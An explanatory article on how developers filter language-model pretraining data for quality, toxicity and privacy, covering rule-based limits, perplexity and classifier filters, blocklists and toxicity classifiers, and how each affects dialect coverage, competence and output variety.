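# Filtering pretraining data for quality, safety and privacy, and what it does to the variety of language models

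## What is a pretraining filter, and what would it mean for it to reduce variety?

Pretraining data filtering is the removal or alteration of text before a language model learns from it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage of text. It acquires most of its language ability during pretraining, a long first stage in which it processes a body of text, or corpus, of trillions of tokens and adjusts its internal weights to predict each one a little better. Developers build most corpora from the open web, which mixes spam, broken pages, pornography and private phone numbers with encyclopedia entries and short stories. They filter this text for quality, safety and privacy, and discard far more than they keep. The concern is that filtering disproportionately removes dialect, writing by and about minority groups, fiction and casual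 talk, and that models become less varied as a result.

Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. Its archive is free to download and holds more than 10 petabytes. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that developers had used filtered copies of the archive to train at least 64% of them.

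### From web page to corpus

Developers tend to process these pages in the same series of steps. They first extract the text by removing code, menus and adverts. A language identifier then predicts each document's language and gives a confidence score. Next, rule-based cleaning removes documents that fall outside set limits on simple measurements, such as document length, average word length or the fraction of lines that end in an ellipsis. Deduplication then removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find because they produce the same hash, a short fingerprint of the text. To find near-copies, many pipelines use MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping runs of characters or words and condenses them into a signature. Documents that share many runs get similar signatures. Developers then score documents for quality, often with a small model that rates how closely each one resembles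 text the model's makers consider good. They also apply safety and privacy filters, which look for toxic or sexual material and for personal information.

These steps can run in a different order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) applies a safety classifier to English and Chinese Common Crawl pages before deduplicating them and scoring their quality. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, masks personal information and scores quality in a single pass, and deduplicates last.

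Even routine filtering steps can remove good text. According to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, rules against boilerplate can exclude valid classical Arabic prose written with vowel marks. Deduplication can collapse parallel dialect sentences, which are similar by design. The developers therefore adjusted their filters for each source.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline from November 2026 that filters for quality, safety and privacy. Reflection, the company that built it, makes open-weight models (anyone can download the trained weights). It started with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers, and had 97 billion documents after parsing them and dropping exact copies. It sorted these into mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, and other languages. Within each group it removed near-copies and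 applied rules, then it ran quality classifiers on every English-language group except mathematics. Removing near-copies cut the general English text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, the rules cut it to 14.9 trillion, and the classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of the original amount.

Reflection used quality scores to rank its English text in twenty tiers, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of it about twice during training. For safety and privacy, it also filtered sexual material out of the corpus and removed sensitive personal information from all of it. Reflection describes these safety and privacy steps in a single paragraph, without thresholds or error rates, so it is hard to judge what else they removed.

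The evidence on rule-based filters is better. Early in filtering, many developers apply rules modelled on those of MassiveWeb, an earlier web corpus, with the usual limits. Reflection ran those rules on the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had chosen for its final corpus. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in total, probably because formulas and code fall outside limits meant for ordinary prose.

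### Scores, thresholds and errors

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits any selection method into a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns the number into a decision. The simplest filter is a score plus a threshold. For example, the first language check for the Hindi model in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) kept documents that a language identifier classed as Hindi with a confidence of at least 0.69. The score can be cruder, such as a count of words from a blocklist. The decision can also be to change part of a document and keep the rest, as when a privacy filter replaces an email address with a placeholder, which is called redaction.

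A filter's recall is the share of unwanted texts it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts it removes. Setting a stricter threshold catches more unwanted text but also removes more acceptable text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both figures for a detector of scanned pages on which the text-recognition software got stuck repeating itself. Recall was 92.0%, and the detector wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages. Even so, about one in ten flagged pages was fine, because clean pages far outnumber faulty ones.

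People agree on what a garbled page looks like, but not on what counts as acceptable writing. Any false positive rate for a quality filter therefore depends on someone's idea of good text. Reflection, for example, had a language model grade samples of web text against handwritten criteria, and used those grades to choose its filtering rules. An average rate can also hide large differences between kinds of text, and these differences build up when developers apply several filters in sequence.

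Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 acceptable documents, 10,000 of them in a dialect. Each filter wrongly removes 10% of the dialect documents that reach it and 2% of the others.

| | Dialect documents | Other documents | Dialect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.00% |
| After one filter | 9,000 | 970,200 | 0.92% |
| After two filters | 8,100 | 950,796 | 0.84% |
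| After three filters | 7,290 | 931,780 | 0.78% |

The first filter's overall false positive rate is 2.08%, and someone who checked only that average would not notice a problem. After three filters, the dialect has lost 27% of its documents and everything else has lost 6%. These figures assume that the filters make mistakes independently. If all three wrongly remove the same documents, the dialect loses only 10% of its documents and its share falls no further than 0.92%.

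### Coverage, competence and output variety

The invented dialect became scarcer in the corpus. People who say that filtering reduces variety sometimes mean only this loss of coverage, and sometimes also mean a loss of competence or output variety. Coverage is how much of each kind of text, by dialect, genre, topic or group, remains in the corpus. Competence is how well the model can predict a kind of text that the filters made scarcer, answer questions put in it, or write it on request. Output variety is how much the model's own texts differ from one another in wording, style and content.

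Coverage is a property of the data, and anyone who has the corpus from before and after filtering can measure it. Coverage plausibly affects competence, since Albalak and colleagues explain that a model generally does well on new text that resembles text well represented in its training data. But the amount of text matters as well as its share. If a dialect made up 0.78% of a 10-trillion-token corpus after filtering, 78 billion tokens of it would remain, and a model might learn the dialect about as well from those as from 100 billion. Finding out would require a test on text in that dialect.

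The link between coverage and output variety is much weaker, and a narrower corpus does not prove that a model's outputs are less varied. A corpus spans every genre, but each answer responds to a single request. Developers could delete half the cookery blogs without making a model's ten answers to a request for a poem any more alike. Some filtering even pushes toward more variety. Deduplication removes repeated text so that what remains is spread over a wider range of documents, and it can reduce memorization, a model's ability to reproduce particular passages of its training text.

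Output variety also depends on what happens after pretraining, such as the choice of temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant through example answers and rewards. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with post-trained versions of the same models on open-ended programming tasks and creative writing prompts. On measures that ignore quality, the versions trained on human preferences were often less varied, especially those trained by reinforcement learning. Similarity among an assistant's stories is therefore weak evidence about the filters on its corpus. A clean test would train two models that differ only in the filter and compare what they write under the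 same settings.

### How to measure each kind of loss

Held-out loss is the usual measure of competence. The tester takes text that the model has never seen, records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it had faced 20 equally likely tokens each time. Some developers, including Reflection, report the loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparison between models with different token vocabularies. The choice of held-out text matters because loss on encyclopedic prose can fall while loss on a dialect rises, and a single average over both may show only the improvement.

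The common measures of output variety count repeated n-grams, which are runs of n words. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number. For example, the two outputs "the cat sat" and "the cat slept" have six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. They have four word pairs, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. Self-BLEU scores each output's overlap with the others using the BLEU formula, then averages the scores. A high self-BLEU means the outputs are alike.

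*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), for example, tested three model set-ups on African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. Each set-up wrote fifty versions of the next turn for each of 100 conversation segments. The fifty versions of a turn shared most of their wording (mean self-BLEU ranged from 0.71 to 0.84), partly because the set-ups wrote them all from the same one-line summary of that turn.

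Measures of word overlap also miss similarities that a reader would notice. Distinct-n counts two jokes as varied if they have the same punchline in different words. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, instead counted distinct answers to a repeated prompt. They drew ten answers from a model and put two in the same group unless a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names counts as the same story. They did the grouping with a classifier trained on their own judgements of 1,000 pairs. It matched human labels on 79% of 100 further pairs, so the counts are rough. Among models of 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers in ten on average, and the far smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7.

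But the small model's answers were often poor. It scored 2.8 out of 10 on a combined measure of novelty and usefulness, and GPT-4o scored 3.3. Shypula and colleagues point out that random tokens would be even more varied, but useless. They therefore give credit only for outputs that are both acceptable and different in meaning. This is easy to check for computer programs. A program is acceptable if it runs without error, and two programs differ in meaning if they return different results on the same test inputs. By this standard the preference-trained models scored higher than the base models, while simpler measures ranked them the other way round.

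The last measure, the effective number of categories, applies to a corpus as well as to a model's outputs. It comes from ecology, where a forest with ten tree species is hardly diverse if 99% of the trees are pines. If pᵢ is the share of category i, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four genres of equal size give an effective number of 4. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have an entropy of 1.28, which gives about 3.6 effective genres. If filtering shifts the shares to 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, the entropy falls to 0.85 and the effective number to about 2.3. A plain count would stay at four, because all four genres are still present.

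Measures in this family weight rare and common categories differently, so they can disagree about the same texts. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds. With ordinary sampling, the first 13,000 words of its text then contained 24% fewer distinct words than at the start, yet the chance that two words drawn at random from that text would be the same had nearly halved. The model had lost many of its rare words but also used the most common ones less often, so its vocabulary was smaller and more evenly used.

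## How do quality filters decide which text is good?

Having a large language model grade every page on the web would cost too much, so developers rely on signs of good writing that are easier to measure. Rules check surface features such as punctuation and repetition. Perplexity filters keep text that a small language model can predict easily. Quality classifiers keep text that resembles a reference set of examples that the developers consider good. Each method removes a lot of junk, but it also removes acceptable text that lacks the sign it checks for.

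### Rules for punctuation, length and repetition

Google researchers built the C4 corpus by filtering a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot with simple rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and removed short lines and lines that mentioned JavaScript or a cookie policy. They also removed whole pages that were too short or that contained "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, a curly bracket (common in computer code) or a word from a blocklist.

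Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested several of these rules while building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. For each version of the data, they trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters and averaged their benchmark scores. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a short passage, the punctuation rule helped more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other rules together helped more than the punctuation rule and removed about 7%, so the team kept them and dropped the punctuation rule.

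The widely copied rules come from MassiveWeb, which DeepMind built to train its model Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) lists the exact limits. They apply to whole pages, and breaking any one of them excludes the page.

| Feature | MassiveWeb excludes a page if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words |
| Average word length | it is under 3 or over 10 characters |
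| Hash signs and ellipses | there is more than one of either per ten words |
| Bullet points | more than 90% of lines start with one |
| Ellipses at line ends | more than 30% of lines have one |
| Words containing a letter | they make up less than 80% of all words |
| Common English words | it has fewer than two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Repeated lines | they make up more than 30% of lines or 20% of characters |

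Further limits cover repeated phrases. The most frequent two-word phrase, for instance, may account for at most 20% of a page's characters.

These limits catch lists of search keywords and broken templates, but some good writing breaks them too. A haiku on a page of its own is too short. A song with three four-line verses and a four-line chorus sung three times has 24 lines, of which 8, or 33%, are repeats, so the filter removes it.

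*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb's methods to other languages, uses the rule about common words to help identify boilerplate, gibberish and text in the wrong language, where such words are often missing. It doesn't treat their presence as a sign of good writing. Its developers built a list for each language from the most frequent words in reference texts. For some languages those texts, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English that many of the listed words were English. The developers had to correct for this because the rule could otherwise have favoured English pages over pages in the intended language.

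DeepMind tested its rules by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples. Filtering clearly lowered loss on held-out article summaries and book passages. The researchers chose plain rules over a classifier trained on a "gold" set such as Wikipedia because such a classifier might favour some demographic groups or erase dialects.

People set MassiveWeb's limits by looking at web pages and picking sensible numbers. Penedo and colleagues wanted a more systematic method and found one through a failed experiment. They had removed from a 2013 snapshot everything that also appeared in later snapshots, and the remaining tenth was worse than what they had removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. They compared this bad sample with a better version of the same snapshot, from which they had removed only duplicates within that snapshot. They computed more than 50 statistics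 on both and looked for values that were more common in the bad sample.

The FineWeb team tested 16 candidate rules and kept the three that raised benchmark scores most. FineWeb excludes a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They can remove many poems as well as menus, because both often have short lines without full stops. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model could write a poem.

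### Predictability as a sign of quality

Perplexity filters use a single score instead of handwritten limits. CC-100, a multilingual corpus, contains only web text to which a small model trained on Wikipedia gave a low perplexity. The model was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, so a low perplexity means that the words follow one another much as they do in Wikipedia.

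Predictable text can still be poor, and *Scaling Language Models* gives repetition as an example. After a neural language model has processed the same sentence five times in a row, it gives the sixth copy a probability close to 1, and the perplexity of the page drops towards 1, the lowest possible value. A page with unusual names, puns or slang is hard to predict even when it is well written.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared this method with others. Their testbed, DCLM, supplies 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and a fixed training recipe, so differences in score should come from the data. Their CORE score is the average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. At 1.4 billion parameters, a model trained on text filtered only by rules and deduplication scored 27.5. The score rose to 28.6 when a language model was asked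 whether each page was suitable for training, to 29.0 with perplexity filtering, and to 30.2, the best result, with a simple quality classifier.

Other plausible filters lowered the score. Keeping pages from the sites with the most incoming links, as measured by PageRank, reduced it to 26.1. Li and colleagues could not repeat most runs often enough to measure chance variation, so a gap of less than half a point, like the one between perplexity filtering and asking a language model to judge pages, is weak evidence that one method is better.

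### Classifiers that learn from examples

To build a quality classifier, developers collect a reference set and a sample of ordinary web pages, train a small model to tell them apart, and use it to score the rest of the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. The reference set combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens.

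OpenAI did not use a fixed threshold. As *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) explains, the filter draws a new random number τ for each document and keeps the document if τ > 1 − s, where s is its score between 0 and 1. The numbers come from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small values and a few large ones. If the distribution starts at zero, the chance of keeping a document is

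P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. GPT-3 used α = 9. A document with a score of 0.9 then has a 42% chance of staying, one with 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, and one with 0 still has a 0.2% chance. A little of everything therefore gets through, however unlike the reference set it is.

*The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus, copies this method and reports that the filter kept 6% of pages at α = 9 and 24% at α = 3. The developers chose α = 3 because it gave them a corpus of the size they needed.

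Li and colleagues built the DCLM classifier four years later with fastText, a program that classifies documents by the words and word pairs in them. They trained it on 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages that had passed the usual rules. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers for training assistants, and from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. From the forum, they used only the highest-scoring answer to each question, and only if it scored at least 5 and the question had at least three comments.

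They then scored every document and kept the top 10%, with no random element. To find out how much the reference set matters, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on text selected with four different sets. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%.

| Reference set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
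| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |

Three of the four classifiers, including the one that imitated GPT-3's reference set, did worse on CORE than no classifier. The benefit came from one choice of examples, which, with a higher learning rate, raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3%. Relaxing the threshold to the top 15% or 20% lowered both scores.

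The winning reference set may have won because it consists of questions and answers, as many benchmarks do. Li and colleagues removed the copied test questions they found in the filtered corpus, and the scores did not fall. This makes copying an unlikely cause, but the classifier may still favour pages written like test material.

The full DCLM pipeline reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this text, with added code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much computation, scored 66%.

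### A small model that imitates a large one

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used a language model's judgement instead of a reference set. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, rate the educational value of 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. The score is cumulative. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic and a second for addressing such a topic more directly, even if the writing is disorganised. To get a third, it must be coherent and introduce ideas from the school curriculum. A page with four points resembles a textbook chapter, and one with five is outstanding teaching material for children. The team aimed the scale at school level so that the model would not favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

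The team then trained a much smaller model to reproduce these ratings. An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers, and the team trained a linear regression on 410,000 of the pages to predict Llama's rating from those numbers. On the other 50,000, the small model identified pages that Llama had rated 3 or more with an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of such pages that the model finds with the share of its selections that Llama also rated 3 or more, so it doesn't measure whether Llama's ratings were right.

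Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computation on H100 graphics processors. Keeping only pages with a rounded score of at least 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, about 9%. The team then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from either the filtered or the unfiltered text. Filtering raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The team chose the threshold to improve results on tests of knowledge and reasoning without losing too much on others such as HellaSwag. The filter also increased the share of text about education and history and reduced the share about business, entertainment and travel.

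Li and colleagues compared the two filtered corpora by training 7-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens of each. The DCLM model scored 50.8% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model 37.3%. But the two models did about equally well when the team scored answers by the probability of their full text rather than of the letter A, B, C or D, so the gap partly reflects how well each model handles the lettered multiple-choice format.

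In *TBDFILTERING*, Google researchers Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) filter pages without training a small model to imitate a large model's ratings. They group pages by similarity and have the large model rate a random sample from each group, using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. They keep a group if nearly all its sampled pages are good, discard it if nearly all are bad, and otherwise split it into smaller groups and repeat the process. Models of up to 4 billion parameters did better on average across eight benchmarks when trained on this selection than on random pages. The method avoids many calls to the large model, but it discards the few good pages in groups that are nearly all bad.

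### Why a classifier ranks documents by a ratio

A classifier trained on a reference set seems to pick the web pages most like that set. The mathematics shows something different. Write p_HQ(x) for the probability of drawing document x from the reference set (HQ stands for high quality), and p_LQ(x) for the probability of drawing it from the web at large. If half the training examples come from each, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x came from the reference set:

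s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

A perfectly trained classifier would give exactly this score. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) turns it into

s = r / (r + 1), where r = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

The score rises with the density ratio r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. Using unequal numbers of examples would change the scores but not the order.

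A document can therefore score highly by being rare on the web. Suppose the reference set and the web both contain plain explanatory articles and worked exam answers, in these invented proportions, and that all documents of the same type are equally likely.

| | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory articles | 8% | 4% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Worked exam answers | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.91 |

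A threshold of 0.8 keeps the exam answers and removes every explanatory article, although the articles are eight times as common as the answers in the reference set. The articles score below the threshold because they are also common on the web.

### Better benchmark scores, worse prediction of the reference set

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested how this affects a model. They trained classifiers with five reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. They used each classifier to score RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, and trained 350-million-parameter models on progressively smaller fractions of the highest-scoring text. They then measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and their loss on held-out text from the reference set.

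Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, loss on that set should have fallen too. It did so only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set. With the other four, loss fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. With the strictest filters based on OpenOrca and on KnowledgePile, a collection of specialised web text, the models predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

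The density ratio explains the rise. For a model that has learned the filtered text perfectly,

loss on the reference set = H(HQ) + KL(HQ ‖ filtered)

H(HQ) is the entropy of the reference set, which does not depend on the filter. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the filtered text differs more from the reference set. In the invented example, the filtered corpus has no explanatory articles, so a model trained on it would be bad at predicting 8% of the reference set.

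Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as a hidden filter on the reference set. To show it, they divided KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring tenth but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. Averaging the loss over all ten produced the U-shaped curve. The highest-scoring tenth was also the closest in content to ARC-Easy. Further training on that tenth improved a model's ARC-Easy score, while further training on the whole set did not.

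They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. Much of the web is noise, so reference documents that resemble the web are probably the weaker ones, and it helps to ignore them. Importance sampling instead selects web pages so that the result matches the reference set as a whole. With OpenOrca as the reference set, it gave a lower loss on that set than the classifier did but worse benchmark accuracy, which supports their conclusion.

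The weak point is the assumption that a reference document is low quality if it resembles the web. It may resemble the web because it is noisy, but also because it is about everyday life or has a conversational tone. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, so we can't use it to distinguish these cases.

They conclude from another experiment that filtered text can be better than the reference set that guided the filter, but the evidence is less convincing than it looks. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus and treated this as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. When they instead used it to train a second classifier and kept the top 1% of the corpus, accuracy rose to 53.8%. But the second model's text had also been selected much more strictly, which may account for some of the gain.

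Another experiment tested whether a classifier's ranking behaves like a scale of quality. The reasoning was that a model trained on cleaner text might predict less clean text even better than a model trained on that less clean text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when text was deliberately made worse by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not hold for classifier scores. Models trained on text with average scores predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% did, possibly because the average text was more diverse. The scores appear to measure similarity of style and subject more than general quality.

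### When style stands in for substance

Without access to the true densities, a real classifier learns whatever features separate the two groups of examples, whether or not they relate to quality. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia as a reference set, they first deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", since 90% of articles have at least one of them and the classifier could have relied on that. Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their classifier trained on OpenOrca, which gave higher scores to short documents because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages.

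Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether quality classifiers give higher scores to text in an encyclopedic style. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

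| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Pages that rose from 2 or below to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia (Mixtral) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia (Nemotron) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, slightly more than the main text. By either figure, changing the style was enough to get a noticeable share of rejected pages past the filter. At a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of pages still got past FineWeb-Edu's classifier this way. All three classifiers use the same embedding model, so their results agree but are not independent.

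Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 domains. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the rewritten versions higher on average in every domain. Science pages were already among the highest scorers before rewriting. The shift was especially large in books and literature, where a rewritten page at the 25th percentile scored almost as high as the median original.

Some of this increase follows from the rating instructions, which reward coherent organisation and a clear, consistent style. Rewriting a messy page can improve both. The average rise of 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale is also modest, and most pages stayed on the same side of the threshold. But some individual increases are harder to defend. A first-person review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76 when the rewrite changed "I" to "a user" and added a heading. FineWeb-Edu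 rounds scores to whole numbers, so the review would now count as a 3 and enter the corpus, though it teaches nothing more than before. The score of a worksheet on binary code barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

The fault lies partly with the ratings that the classifiers imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model that supplied the original ratings. That gap probably overstates the error on ordinary pages, because the sample came from the pages whose scores had changed most with rewriting. Still, a small model trained on ratings that are too high will tend to rate pages too highly as well, and anyone who wants to get poor or malicious text into a corpus could exploit that.

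The experiment only rewrote ordinary web prose as encyclopedic prose. It shows that a change of style can get weak material past a filter, but it doesn't measure how much good material filters reject because of its style. Researchers could measure this by rewriting textbook passages as chatty first-person posts without changing the facts.

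## How is toxic and sexual text filtered out, and what does the model lose with it?

A page can pass a quality filter and still be hateful or pornographic. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested this on Common Crawl sentences that mention a known person. A quality classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept over 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. One trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 45% and kept 69% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences were more likely than the rest to pass either classifier, so developers who want to exclude them need separate filters.

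### What developers do and what they disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and their corpora and found eight strategies for keeping out harmful text. Developers of early models such as BERT relied on trusted sources, mainly Wikipedia and books. Others used pages that people had linked to, or quality classifiers. Some developers targeted harm more directly. Google removed pages containing words on a blocklist from C4, and the Falcon developers also blocked a list of web addresses. The developers of Qwen, Gemma and the open corpus Dolma used toxicity classifiers. For the multilingual model BLOOM, researchers chose which websites to include at hackathons. A few companies cite only an internal policy, as Google did for Gemini.

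Developers have disclosed less over time about how they filter harmful text. Google released C4 in filtered and unfiltered versions, so outsiders could see what the filter had removed. For Gemma, it disclosed little more than that it had used rules and classifiers against harmful or low-quality content. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey found no description of harm filtering in the reports on DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral. They think developers lost interest in this stage as they came to rely on post-training for safety. Their survey ends with models from about the end of 2024, but Reflection was similarly brief in November 2026, giving safety and privacy filtering a single paragraph. Most evidence on how these filters affect a model therefore comes from small models that researchers trained to study them.

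### Word lists and banned addresses

The C4 blocklist is a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, and otherwise bad words", and a single match excludes a page. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied the list to a version of C4 that had not yet been filtered with it. The list removed 21% of that text and 29% of the Pile, which includes many books.

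A list matches a word whatever its meaning. In the Common Crawl sentences about known people, the most frequent matches included "sex", "nude" and "dick", which is also a man's name. Stranisci and Hardmeier also tried a list of hate-speech terms, and two of its five most frequent matches were "married to" and "of white".

Lists also miss harmful text that uses ordinary words. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It labelled 2.2% of Common Crawl pages as harmful sexual content, but only 0.5% of C4 pages. The shares labelled as promoting illegal activities were almost the same, at 0.8% for Common Crawl and 0.7% for C4. This pattern is consistent with C4's use of a list made up mostly of sexual words, though C4 went through other filters too.

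Address lists are even simpler. The makers of Falcon used a partly automated process to build a list of banned sites, and removed everything from them. This takes little computation because the text doesn't have to be analysed. It works well for sites that publish only pornography, but badly for sites with mixed content. Mendu and colleagues give a Reddit thread attacking conservatives as an example of a toxic page, and a list could exclude it only by banning that address or all of Reddit. New sites also get through until someone adds them to the list.

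### Classifiers trained on comments

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage instead of looking for single words. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. People rated comments from online forums for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and Perspective learned to predict their ratings as a score from 0 to 1. In its documentation, Jigsaw recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. Dolma's developers used a fastText model, which takes less compute to run, and trained it on Jigsaw's public collection of rated comments.

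Classifiers often flag different text as toxic. On the same set of sentences, Perspective flagged 459 at a threshold of 0.8, the fastText model flagged 2,649, and profanity-check, which the makers of the Pile used, flagged 2,155. Profanity-check agreed with only 36% of the fastText model's choices. Developers who switch classifiers may therefore remove quite different text, even if the total amount stays the same.

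Web pages are also much longer than comments, and they often quote other people. To use Perspective on pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and took the highest score, so one quoted insult can be enough to get a long article flagged. In their test, Perspective caught 51% of the toxic pages, and 20% of the pages it flagged were not toxic. Longpre and colleagues add that it wrongly flags some neutral text and reflects the norms of the people who rated the comments, which matters particularly for dialect and for writing about minority groups.

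### Language models that follow a rubric

A large language model can make more use of context. Mendu and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-4o to separate toxic pages, such as a call to riot, from "topical" ones, such as a news report about a riot. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. The instructions cover hate and violence, misinformation and bias, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm.

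In a test on 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 13% of the pages it flagged were not toxic. It did worse on hate and violence, catching 61%, mainly because of news pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. With the same instructions, Google's Gemma 2 27B caught only 23% of toxic pages. On the open web, a larger share of flagged pages would probably be non-toxic, because only about 4% of Common Crawl is toxic, compared with at most a third of the test pages.

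Distinguishing topical pages from toxic ones matters because topical pages are common. In FineWeb, 10.6% of pages were topical and 3.9% were toxic, so a filter that removed both would discard nearly three acceptable pages for every toxic one. To make filtering affordable, Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate GPT-4o's labels. The classifier made the same mistake with news reports. The researchers have not trained a language model on the filtered text, so the effect on competence is unknown.

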